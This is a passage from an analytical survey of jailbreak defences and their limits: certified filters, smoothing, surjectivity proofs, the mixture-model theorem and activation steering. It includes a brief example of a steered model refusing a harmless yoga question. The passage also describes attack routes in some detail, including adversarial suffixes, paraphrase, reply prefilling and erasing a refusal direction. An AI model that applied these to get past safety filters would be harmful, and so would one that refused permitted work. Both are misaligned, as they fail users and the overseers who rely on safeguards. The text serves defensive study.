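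So with the Llama 2 filter, at most 8% of attempts on these requests can get through on average, whatever ending of up to d tokens the attacker adds, and the chatbot may still refuse some of those. No amount of red-teaming could establish such an upper bound on the attack success rate. However, the bound applies only to single attempts, because Llama 2's verdicts are partly random and an attacker can try again. DistilBERT always gives the same verdict on the same text, so repeating a prompt doesn't help. Its perfect score doesn't prove that it catches every such request, since a filter that missed 2.5% of them would still catch 120 in a row about 5% of the time.

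When Kumar and colleagues optimised 20-token endings to fool the DistilBERT filter without erase-and-check, it let every harmful request through. With d = 20, the erase-and-check guarantee covers endings of that length, and the procedure would have blocked all of those requests.

### False alarms and cost

A filter that labelled everything harmful would have a certified rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the false alarm rate. At d = 20, erase-and-check wrongly blocked about 3% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 as its filter and about 2% using DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, on subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie. Legitimate questions about poisons or explosives would probably cause more false alarms.

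Each extra check increases the chance of blocking a harmless prompt. If a filter had a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each version of a harmless prompt, and the errors were independent, 21 checks would block 10% of harmless prompts. Erasing words can also make a harmless question look harmful, as when "How do I kill a process in Linux?" becomes "How do I kill a". To reduce such errors, Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to treat fragments of safe prompts as safe, and told Llama 2 to label incomplete requests harmless.

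The guarantee itself causes some false alarms. If the filter flags "How do I make a bomb", the method must also block "How do I make a bomb disposal robot for a school project?", because erasing the end leaves the flagged text. Chen and colleagues likewise note that a short addition can change what a request means, so a certificate that covers additions of any length can mislead.

Attackers can also put text at the start or in the middle of a message. Kumar and colleagues extend the guarantee to these cases by erasing more combinations of tokens, but the number of checks grows quickly. The table gives the number of checks for a message of 100 tokens, of which the attacker added at most six.

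| Where the added tokens may be | What the method erases | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last one to six tokens | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | Every block of one to six tokens | 586 |
| Scattered anywhere | Every set of one to six tokens | About 1.27 billion |

The DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt on a high-end graphics processor for a single block of up to 30 tokens. It took 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens, even though the test prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters its tokens.

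A shortcut is to check only a random selection of the erased versions. In tests, checking 30% of them caught more than 90% of the attacks in under 0.03 seconds. But the shortcut has no guarantee, and the attacks were designed to fool the filter on its own. The 90% is therefore an ordinary red-teaming result, and attackers who adapt to the shortcut might be able to lower it.

### What the certificate leaves open

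The guarantee covers only requests that the filter already catches when nothing has been added. If the filter misses a request, erase-and-check may miss it too, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the Llama 2 version is ineffective for the remaining 8%. An attacker can choose the request and its wording, and doesn't need to add anything if the filter misses it, so the average over a fixed list may not be a good guide.

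The guarantee also doesn't cover additions of more than d tokens or changes to the request itself. If the attacker translates the request, puts it in code or spreads it across a story, the filter may not recognise any of the erased versions as harmful. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested attacks that spread the harmful intent through the wording. The average success rate was 13.33% with no defence and 13.16% with erase-and-check, regardless of how much it erased.

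Erase-and-check proves that a large class of prompts cannot reach any harmful output, because the filter blocks them before they get to the model. It does not prove that other prompts, even short ones, cannot reach harmful outputs. The proof also holds only while the filter is in place.

### Certificates for altered requests

Later methods are meant to cover changes to the request as well as text added to it. Most use randomised smoothing, in which a program makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs a filter or model on each, and combines the results by averaging or voting.

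Chen and colleagues smoothed a safety detector that scores prompts from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. In one version, the program hides each token with probability β in each copy and averages the scores. Suppose the attacker replaces d tokens. In a share β^d of the copies, all the replaced tokens are hidden, and those copies are indistinguishable from copies of the original request. In the worst case, the detector gives all the other copies a score of 0. If the original request had an average score of p, the altered one therefore has an average of at least

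p − (1 − β^d).

With p = 1 and β = 0.1, this guarantees an average of 0.1 after one replacement and 0.01 after two. To give a useful guarantee, the system has to block prompts with very low averages. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, or about one flagged copy in 22,000. With a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, they could guarantee detection after an average of 2.00 replaced tokens, or 2.02 in a version that swaps tokens at random instead of hiding them. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 in a set of representative cases, the average number of replaced tokens they could guarantee against fell to zero.

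The number is small partly because of the requests themselves. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that someone would have to remove about three tokens from a request, on average, to make it harmless. A guarantee covering many more replacements would therefore force the detector to flag harmless text. But a paraphrase can replace nearly every token and keep the harmful meaning. Better smoothing can't fix this, because the number of replaced tokens is a poor measure of how much a request's meaning has changed.

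The same difficulty affects Certified Semantic Smoothing, the method Cheng, Yang and colleagues propose in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026). It keeps the fixed parts of a prompt, randomly removes tokens from the rest, and uses a model trained to handle the gaps. Despite the method's name, its certificate limits the number of changed tokens, not the change in meaning. In tests on Llama 3, the method cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, but the certificate does not guarantee that rate. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes another smoothing defence, which needs no access to a model's internals and so can protect closed models.

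Some guarantees also depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, changes random characters in copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the replies are jailbroken. Its certificate, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out in full, assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters change. If each altered copy has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, a vote among ten copies succeeds 99.4% of the time, counting ties as successes. If the chance is 40%, the vote succeeds only 37% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

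*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. In tests with two kinds of automated attack, success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, without dropping abruptly to zero. The paper instead assumes that an attack fails with at least a stated probability after enough changes, and derives the defence's chance of success from measured data. This is more realistic, but the resulting probability applies only to attacks that behave like the ones in the data, and does not limit how often attackers could succeed by looking for jailbreaks that survive such changes.

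### A limit on fast filters

All these guarantees depend on a filter or model that recognises harmful requests. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can do this reliably. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which take a set amount of computing time to solve and have no shortcut. Roughly, an attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not, so the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

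The theorem shows only that such models exist, and the paper notes that the one it constructs may behave in contrived ways. The theorem therefore does not prove that filters must fail on today's chatbots. It is also consistent with the erase-and-check guarantee, because the filter misses a request hidden in a puzzle even before anyone adds a token.

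## Whether every output has an input that produces it

Some researchers have tried to prove that every output is reachable however the developer trains the model, which is the opposite of what defenders want. Soatto and colleagues assumed a condition like this, called surjectivity, but could not test it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved a version of it for the transformer, the design behind GPT and most other language models. However, the inputs in their proof are vectors, not words, so it implies much less about jailbreaks than it first seems to.

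### What "almost always surjective" means

Some networks can't produce every output. For example, an attention layer whose parameters are all zero outputs zero whatever the input. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore call a design almost always surjective if, for almost all parameter settings, almost every output has an input that produces it. "Almost" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a parameter setting drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being an exception.

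They argue that this is the right standard because training involves so much randomness that a finished model is very unlikely to be one of the exceptions. This argument is plausible but not proven, since training does not draw parameters from a known distribution. Their main result for transformers doesn't depend on the argument, because the proof holds for every parameter setting.

### Why a transformer block can output any vector

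A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, and modern designs surround both kinds with the same two steps. Before the layer, a normalisation step rescales the input vector x so that its length stays below a fixed limit, however long x is. After the layer, a residual connection adds the original x to the result. With N for the normalisation and f for the layer, the whole block computes

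g(x) = x + f(N(x)).

The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If a continuous function sends every point of a solid ball to a point of the same ball, the theorem guarantees that at least one point stays where it is.

Because N(x) never leaves a fixed ball and f is continuous, f(N(x)) has a maximum length, M. For any target vector y, an input x produces y if x + f(N(x)) = y, or equivalently if x = F(x), where F(x) = y − f(N(x)). The length of F(x) is at most |y| + M, so F maps the ball of radius |y| + M into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, some point x* in this ball satisfies F(x*) = x*, so the block turns x* into y.

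For example, suppose x is a single number instead of a vector, f(N(x)) always lies between −3 and 3, and the target is 10. At x = 7 the block outputs at most 10, and at x = 13 it outputs at least 10. The output changes continuously between the two, so it must equal 10 somewhere.

Safety training changes f, and so changes which x produces y, but some x must still produce y. The same proof works for a sequence of vectors, treated as a single long vector. It also extends to a stack of blocks, because the last block has an input that produces y, the block before it has an input that produces that input, and so on back to the first block.

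Even with a system prompt, an attacker who can freely choose the final input vector can produce any output vector at that position, because each position's output in GPT-style models depends only on the inputs at that position and earlier ones.

### Which components are surjective

Without normalisation and a residual connection, the individual layers often cannot produce every output. In the table, "no" means that some outputs are unreachable for a non-negligible share of parameter settings.

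| Component | Almost always surjective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attention or feed-forward layer with normalisation before it and a residual connection around it | Yes | The proof above |
| Simplest form of linear attention, which drops the exponential from the weights | Yes | Long inputs give even longer outputs in nearly every direction |
| Standard attention layer alone | No | For some parameters, a bounded first output forces the second to be bounded too |
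| Feed-forward layer alone, with the common ReLU or GeLU functions | No | For some parameters, one entry of the output can't fall below a fixed value |
| Feed-forward layer alone, with the leaky ReLU function | Under a condition on the weights | The condition prevents the layer from collapsing any direction |

Jiang and Haghtalab list the leaky ReLU layer as surjective without qualification in their summary, but their theorem for it includes the condition.

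The theorem by Bhargava and colleagues is consistent with both the "no" for standard attention and the "yes" for the full block. The surjectivity proof for the full block depends on the residual connection, which the theorem leaves out, and assumes the attacker can choose vectors of any length.

### The test on GPT-2

Jiang and Haghtalab tested their theory on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They looked for inputs that would produce 20 sentences of up to 37 words from 2025 *New York Times* articles and 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words. A search program worked from left to right, adjusting one input vector at a time until the model's output at that position matched the target. It succeeded on all 45 targets, taking about ten seconds per token.

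The newspaper sentences could not have been in GPT-2's training data. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore warn against treating a model's ability to output a text as proof that it was trained on that text, especially when the input is unusual.

The test differs from a jailbreak in two ways. First, the search used a separate input vector of hundreds of numbers for every token of the sentence. The input therefore held far more information than the output, much like a prompt that includes the text the model is told to repeat. Second, the researchers read one token from each position, whereas GPT-2 usually generates text by choosing a token and adding it to the input before choosing the next. The result is a lower bound on what someone can produce with full control of the input vectors, and it doesn't include a typed prompt that works.

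### Why the proof does not cover typed prompts

A person typing into a chatbot can supply only the vectors in a fixed table, where the software looks up each token. *Distribution Prompting* (2025), which searches for prompts that produce a chosen probability distribution over the next token, identifies this restriction as a limit on what ordinary text prompts can do. Someone running an open-weight model can bypass the table and supply any vectors, which is close to activation steering.

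Even freely chosen vectors have limits. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that carefully tuned vectors steer models very effectively but could not turn a model trained to predict coins of every possible bias into an ideal predictor for a mixture of two coins. This doesn't contradict the surjectivity theorem, which concerns one chosen output, whereas an ideal predictor has to give the right output after every possible series of flips.

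Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that surjectivity fails as soon as a model generates a second output from its first. Normalisation limits how much each block can add to a vector, so a whole network can move the vector at any position by at most some distance C. In the version they analyse, the model reads its first output vector, b₁, as its next input. The second output vector, b₂, must therefore satisfy

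|b₂ − b₁| ≤ C.

If C is 5, for instance, no prompt can produce two successive output vectors that are 6 apart. This holds for every parameter setting, even if the attacker chooses all the vectors in the prompt.

A robot is more exposed than a chatbot in this respect, because it receives a new camera image or sensor reading before each movement, while a chatbot receives no new input from the user as it writes a reply. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that for one common type of robot controller, almost any sequence of actions results from some sequence of observations.

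The failure of surjectivity for generated text offers defenders little protection, though Jiang and Haghtalab call it "arguably reassuring". The theorem rules out pairs of vectors, but a real chatbot converts each output vector into a token before it continues, and many vectors lead to the same token. The theorem does not show that C is small enough to make even one pair of tokens unreachable. Jiang and Haghtalab also acknowledge that a model that isn't surjective may still be able to produce every harmful output, because the outputs it can't produce may all be harmless.

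### Counting prompts and outputs

Counting proves that typed prompts can't reach most long outputs. Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces only one output, so a set of prompts can't reach more outputs than it has prompts. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 5.9 × 10^44 prompts of at most ten tokens and about 5.2 × 10^447 outputs of 100 tokens. Whatever the model's parameters, these prompts can reach at most about one in 10^403 of those outputs.

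There are fewer prompts shorter than n tokens than there are outputs of n tokens, so a model can produce every n-token output only if it accepts prompts of at least n tokens. The prompt and the output must share the model's context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can process at once. No model can therefore produce every text of a given length if that length is more than half its window.

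This proves that some outputs are unreachable, but it limits only how many outputs can be reached, not which ones. Almost all of the 10^447 strings are gibberish that no attacker wants. If a harmful answer of 100 tokens has 50 places where either of two words would do, it has about 10^15 wordings. The 10^44 ten-token prompts far outnumber these wordings, and the attacker needs to reach only one of them. The counting argument therefore gives no upper bound on exposure to jailbreaks, even for prompts this short.

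### Non-zero probability and surjectivity

Surjectivity means that, for any output, someone could choose an input to produce it. Sampling without a cutoff already gives every output some chance of following any prompt, but this means only that the output could occur by luck.

A model that ignores its prompt could write each sentence as a polite one with probability 99.9% and as an insult with probability 0.1%. An insult could then follow any prompt, but no prompt would make one more likely. A program that always picks the more likely kind of sentence would never produce an insult.

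Jiang and Haghtalab argue that surjectivity gives the attacker control over the next token. A language model scores each token by taking the dot product of its final vector, b, with a fixed vector for that token. An attacker who can produce any b can choose a very long one that points in the same direction as the desired token's vector. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that this token's probability then approaches 1.

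Being able to produce every vector does not guarantee being able to produce every token, because for some sets of token vectors, certain tokens never get the highest score. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. If b is positive, the token with value 3 scores highest, and if b is negative, the token with value 1 does, so the token with value 2 never does. This problem can't arise if all the token vectors are distinct and have the same length. The GPT-2 test suggests that it is rare in practice, since the search succeeded on all 650 words in the random strings.

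### A model as a mixture of good and bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, took a different approach that does apply to text prompts. They assume that a model behaves like a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one ill behaved. Before the model reads any prompt, the ill-behaved writer has a small weight, α. In symbols, the probability of a text s is

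P(s) = α·P₋(s) + (1 − α)·P₊(s),

where P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the ill-behaved and well-behaved writers would produce it.

A prompt acts as evidence about which of them is writing. By the ordinary rules of probability, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved writer after the prompt s are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

An attacker therefore wants text that the ill-behaved writer would be much more likely to produce than the well-behaved one. Wolf and colleagues assume that, however long the ill-behaved writer's text gets, each new sentence adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s). So for any n, some prompt of n sentences multiplies the odds in favor of the ill-behaved writer by at least exp(βn).

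Suppose α is one in a million and β is 2. After seven well-chosen sentences the odds are about even, and after ten they are about 485 to 1 in favour of the ill-behaved writer. If safety training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about three and a half more sentences.

To state the theorem, they score every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They assume that the ill-behaved writer's average score is at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and a sufficient length for it, in sentences, is

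(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

This gives a lower bound on exposure if the assumptions hold. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama models that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20 for two behaviours, agreeableness and hostility to immigration. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives two to seven sentences.

Under further assumptions, the result extends to common defences. A system prompt increases the sufficient length roughly in proportion to its own length. Refusals earlier in a conversation also count as evidence for the well-behaved writer, so the attacker must write more to outweigh them. If the developer generates n replies and shows the best one, the sufficient length rises by log(n)/β. Choosing the best of 1,000 replies would add about 1.4 sentences if β were 5.

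### Testing the mixture on Llama 2

Nobody can extract an ill-behaved writer from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues made a substitute by training a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat, a safety-trained model, to show the bad side of a behaviour. They then used text from this copy to prompt the original, which behaved more like the copy as the prompts grew longer. The theory predicted a change after about three sentences, close to what they observed. A system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

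This is good evidence that a few sentences of bad text can lead a model to produce more of it. But disagreeable remarks are very different from instructions for a chemical weapon, and models with safety training probably resist the two requests differently.

The same experiment on a version without safety training gave an estimate of β only a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that a prompt can single it out more easily. In their formula, rarer bad behaviour (a smaller α) lengthens the sufficient prompt, while more distinct behaviour (a larger β) shortens it. The conjecture rests on two behaviours and on imperfect substitutes for the two writers.

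### The disputed assumptions

According to the abstract, prompts can trigger "any behavior that has a finite probability" within the framework. This is false without the framework's assumptions. The imaginary model that insults people 0.1% of the time at random is a counterexample, because no prompt affects it. It does not fit the framework because it has no persistently ill-behaved writer, which would keep producing insults for as long as it wrote. Instead, the chance that the model produces mostly insults shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

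The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of a persistent bad writer, one that stays bad after every prompt and that the model will imitate given enough evidence. The rest of the proof is a fairly simple calculation. Real models respond to evidence about what kind of text they are continuing, and many jailbreaks ask a model to play a malicious character. But a model could also learn to break character, or to treat a long run of hateful text as a reason to refuse. If it could do so after any prompt, no writer would always stay bad, and the theorem would not apply.

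The guarantee also covers only the next sentence. Wolf and colleagues say one could score paragraphs instead, with different values of α and β. That would bring the result closer to a real jailbreak, where the reply has to stay harmful and be correct for many steps. A working synthesis route, for example, requires knowledge of chemistry as well as persistent bad behavior.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that developers could, in theory, limit prompt length as a safeguard, because a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt to attack. But their formula gives a length that is sufficient for an attack, and they acknowledge that shorter prompts may also work. Their theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a limit below that length would prevent attacks, because it puts no upper bound on what shorter prompts can do.

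### Whether safety training can be enough

Jiang and Haghtalab treat surjectivity as further evidence that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence. They contrast safety training with filters, which discard harmful text after the model has produced it. If every output has an input that produces it regardless of the parameters, then training, which only changes the parameters, cannot make harmful outputs unreachable, but a filter outside the model can still block them.

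The argument has a gap, because the theorem applies only to an attacker who can supply arbitrary vectors. Someone with that access usually has the model's parameters and can also switch off the filters. On a closed model, the developer can enforce filters, but users can send only text, which the theorem doesn't cover. Surjectivity alone therefore gives no reason to prefer filters to training in either case.

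Surjectivity is also a poor measure of danger. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that even the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is surjective. They present surjectivity as a way to study an attacker's control over a model separately from the dangerous knowledge the model contains.

Even when a suitable input exists, an attacker may be unable to find it. Cryptographers design hash functions so that finding an input for a given output is infeasible, even if many such inputs exist. Jiang and Haghtalab accept that finding an input for a chosen model output may be just as intractable in the worst case. But they argue that attackers need to solve only some harmful cases, and that the number of known jailbreaks suggests computing power is rarely the obstacle. Their argument is reasonable, but it rests on successful attacks, such as the text prompts that Li and colleagues found for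 nearly all of their harmful strings on Llama-3.1 8B, rather than on the theorem.

The prompts in Wolf and colleagues' theorem are easier to find. The researchers prove that, under one more assumption, most texts by the ill-behaved writer will work as prompts if they are long enough. An attacker can't sample from that writer directly, but the researchers' experiment succeeded with a substitute they had trained on examples of bad behaviour. If these assumptions hold for a model, attackers don't need an elaborate search.

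An attacker may also need to know the harmful text in advance, since the search for an input starts from a chosen output. This is not much of an obstacle to attacking a robot, because an attacker may know exactly which movement would make a drone hit someone. It matters more for a language model, because an attacker gains nothing from a recipe they already have.

Jiang and Haghtalab answer that the attacker may need to know only the beginning of the output. In many jailbreaks, the attacker tries to make the reply start with a phrase such as "Sure, the answer is", after which the model is more likely to continue with information the attacker didn't have. But surjectivity concerns only the part that the attacker specifies. Whether the model continues with a recipe or a refusal depends on the probabilities it assigns to each after that opening.

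## Steering a model from inside compared with prompting it

Someone who runs an open-weight model can steer its internal activations as well as write its prompts. Adding a single vector to those activations can make a safety-trained model stop refusing, and many researchers take this as evidence that safety training is fragile. They disagree about whether it also shows that a text prompt could jailbreak the same model.

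### How activation steering works

Each layer of a model updates the vector for every token, and the value of that vector at a given layer is the token's activation. To steer the model, a program adds a fixed vector v to the activations at a chosen layer. If r is the normal activation and λ is a number that sets the strength, the steered activation is

r̃ = r + λv.

In control terms, λv is a second control input alongside the text.

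The usual way to find v is to take a difference of means. The researcher collects one set of prompts, D₊, that shows some property and another, D₋, that doesn't, and records an activation r(x) for each prompt x. The steering vector is the average over the first set minus the average over the second:

v = (1/|D₊|) Σ r(x) − (1/|D₋|) Σ r(y), with x ranging over D₊ and y over D₋.

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two harmful requests have activations (6, 1) and (4, 3), which average (5, 2). Two harmless ones have (2, 3) and (0, 1), which average (1, 2). The difference between the averages is v = (4, 0). A new harmful request has activation (5.5, 2.5). Subtracting v gives (1.5, 2.5), which lies between the two harmless activations.

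Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they erased this direction from every activation, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". Making the erasure permanent cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Arditi and colleagues concluded that current safety training is brittle.

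The later paper *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, rather than a single direction, although steering along any of them has much the same effect.

Prompting sometimes works better than an internal edit. On Llama 2 70B with its default system prompt, the permanent edit succeeded on 4.4% of harmful requests, while a search that optimised a separate text prompt for each request succeeded on 36%. Without the system prompt, the edit's success rate rose to 62.9%.

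### Different prompts give different activations

If a prompt could produce exactly the activations that steering produces, the model would write the same text, but such a prompt may not exist.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at their last tokens. A function with this property, that no two inputs share an output, is injective. For prompts s and s′ and model parameters Θ, the proof considers the squared distance

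h(Θ) = |r(s; Θ) − r(s′; Θ)|².

The function h is real-analytic, meaning that a power series equals it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, just as x² − 4 is zero only at 2 and −2. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one parameter setting at which h is not zero, so a model with random starting parameters has probability zero of giving the two prompts the same activation. They also prove that ordinary training has probability zero of moving the parameters into the set where h is zero.

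They then searched 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, for counterexamples and found no two prompts with the same activation in any of the models they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last, far above their threshold of 0.000001 for a match.

Because no two prompts share an activation, a program can work backwards from activations to the prompt. One such program, SipIt, tries tokens at the first position until one produces the recorded activation, then does the same at each later position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2's activations without error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

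### Why steered activations match no prompt

The number of prompts that fit in a context window is finite, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who can supply arbitrary input vectors, so it doesn't conflict with Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity theorem.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely moves an activation to a point that no prompt produces. They consider adding a random steering vector to one layer's activation while the model reads prompt A. For any other prompt B, only one vector turns A's activation into B's, which is the difference between the two activations. There are finitely many prompts, so only finitely many vectors produce a match, and a random draw misses all of them with probability 1.

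Difference-of-means vectors come from the same model as the activations, so they are not random. If D₊ contained only prompt B and D₋ only prompt A, then v would be the difference between their activations, and steering A's activation would produce B's. The theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set. The proof follows the same plan as the injectivity proof. The squared distance between the steered activation and another prompt's activation is a real-analytic function of the parameters, and Mishra and colleagues construct a parameter setting at which it is not zero.

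They also assume that no position has the same token in every prompt in a set. Taken literally, this is false for chat models, because their software puts the same markers at the start and end of every message. Those markers appear in both sets and should largely cancel in the difference, so the proof can probably be repaired.

Finally, an adversary could choose v to make A's activation equal B's at one token. Mishra and colleagues prove that the two activations almost surely differ again at the next token, because making them equal there would take a different v.

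In these theorems, "almost surely" refers to probability over the model's random initial parameters, not over prompts or attacks. The proofs also treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes this limitation for the injectivity proof.

### Tests on three small models

Mishra and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with about 1 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion. They steered the models away from refusal on ten harmful requests and towards an "evil" persona on ten open-ended questions, then ran SipIt on the activations.

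With normal activations, SipIt recovered the prompts, and the distance to the correct token's activation was close to zero. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered that prompt as it would without steering.

This test is limited because SipIt searches only for prompts of the same length as the original. At the first position, it can compare the steered activation only with those of single tokens, of which Llama has about 128,000. A longer prompt could put other text before the request and produce activations that SipIt does not check.

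In a second test, the researchers used longer prompts, placing up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the real request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama refused less often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. The other two models' activations didn't match the steered ones either, though the distances grew only slightly.

They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which probably overstates the effect of the examples. In one sample, Llama was asked for a program to hack into a secure network and, after 64 examples, offered a social media campaign to promote one.

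The theorem does not cover quantised models, whose parameters developers round heavily to save memory. The researchers repeated both tests on a 4-bit version of Llama and again found no match. Nikolaou and colleagues also tested 4-bit and 8-bit models and found no two prompts that produced the same activation.

### From activations to harmful text

The theorem rules out a prompt that reproduces steered activations exactly, but not one that produces the same text through different activations. Mishra and colleagues found such a prompt by showing Llama 3.2 a steered reply and telling it to copy the reply, which it did word for word. Copying doesn't help an attacker, but it shows that a prompt can reach an output even when no prompt can reach the steered activations behind it. Mishra and colleagues write in a caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", which is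 true only if "behavior" means the activations themselves.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* extends the injectivity proof to a model's next-token probabilities. Two wordings of a question about France's capital therefore almost surely give different probabilities, but both can still produce "Paris" under greedy decoding.

The theorem applies even when the added random vector has a length of one billionth. Almost surely, no prompt produces the resulting activation, but the model will nearly always write the same text as before. An unreachable activation is therefore no evidence that the output is unreachable, and the theorem puts no upper bound on exposure to jailbreaks.

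Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that text attacks may succeed by other means. They tested one on 572 harmful requests by forcing the model's reply to begin with "Here", which a user can do only if the service lets them write the start of the reply. The table gives the share of replies without a stock refusal phrase.

| Model | No attack | Reply begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
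| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

In latent adversarial training, the developer trains a model to behave safely while a program disturbs its activations. The last row is the paper's best evidence that steering can succeed where text fails, but it covers only one crude text attack. In the other rows, a single word did nearly as well as steering on every model except Gemma.

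### Prompts that come close

Under greedy decoding, a prompt that brought the activations close enough to their steered values would produce the same text as steering, because a small enough change in the activations leaves the most probable token the same. Mishra and colleagues leave this possibility to future work, and the evidence from other researchers is mixed.

Some research suggests that steering affects models very differently from prompting. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied simple tasks, such as naming the day four days after Monday, and found that moving activations in a straight line by adding a vector produced output probabilities far from those the model gives without steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that an instruction in the prompt changes the activations of some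 later tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas common steering methods change every token's activations by the same amount.

Other results suggest that prompts can reproduce the part of the activation change that matters for jailbreaking. Arditi and colleagues examined a string of characters that jailbreaks a small Qwen model when added to harmful requests. The string reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, much as steering does. They studied only one string and one model. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searches directly for text whose activations approximate steered ones.

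Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove that, under certain conditions, steering one token has exactly the same effect on one part of an attention layer as adding a token to the prompt. This is compatible with the theorem of Mishra and colleagues because Zhu and Zhu construct a vector that imitates a given prompt, whereas an attacker limited to text would need to find a prompt that imitates a given vector. They also do not extend the result to a whole model.

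Prompts and steering could have similar effects on behaviour even if the activations they produce are never close to each other. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats both as ways of changing how strongly a model believes that a concept applies. Examples in the prompt add evidence, and steering shifts the starting belief. In the mixture model of Wolf and colleagues, steering would correspond to raising α, the initial weight of the ill-behaved writer, and a long enough prompt could raise the writer's final odds just as much. Mishra and colleagues object that the two methods produce different activations. This is a good reason not to treat them as the same mechanism, but it doesn't refute a theory about their effects on behaviour.

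### What internal tests add

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to a model's internals even if its users will only ever send text. Some failures are easier to find by changing activations than by trying prompts. They also argue that if a model stays safe under such changes, auditors can be more confident about its worst behaviour in response to text prompts. When they wrote, most of the direct evidence for this came from image models.

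Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested the idea on language models. They used eight methods to make 64 versions of Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology, and added one version that other researchers had released. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of text attack and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the model's activations or parameters. Models that were more vulnerable to text attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to attacks on activations. The better of two fine-tuning attacks, which retrain the model briefly, did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. Compared with separate text attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute had kept secret, it did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

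A tester could therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what text attacks might achieve. But the estimate can be too low, since text attacks did better than fine-tuning on a few models, and it can also be far too high. One of the best forgetting methods cut the model's score on hazardous biology questions from 70% to 26%. The best text attack raised the score only to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Either text attackers can recover very little from this model, or the five text attacks were too weak to show how much they can recover.

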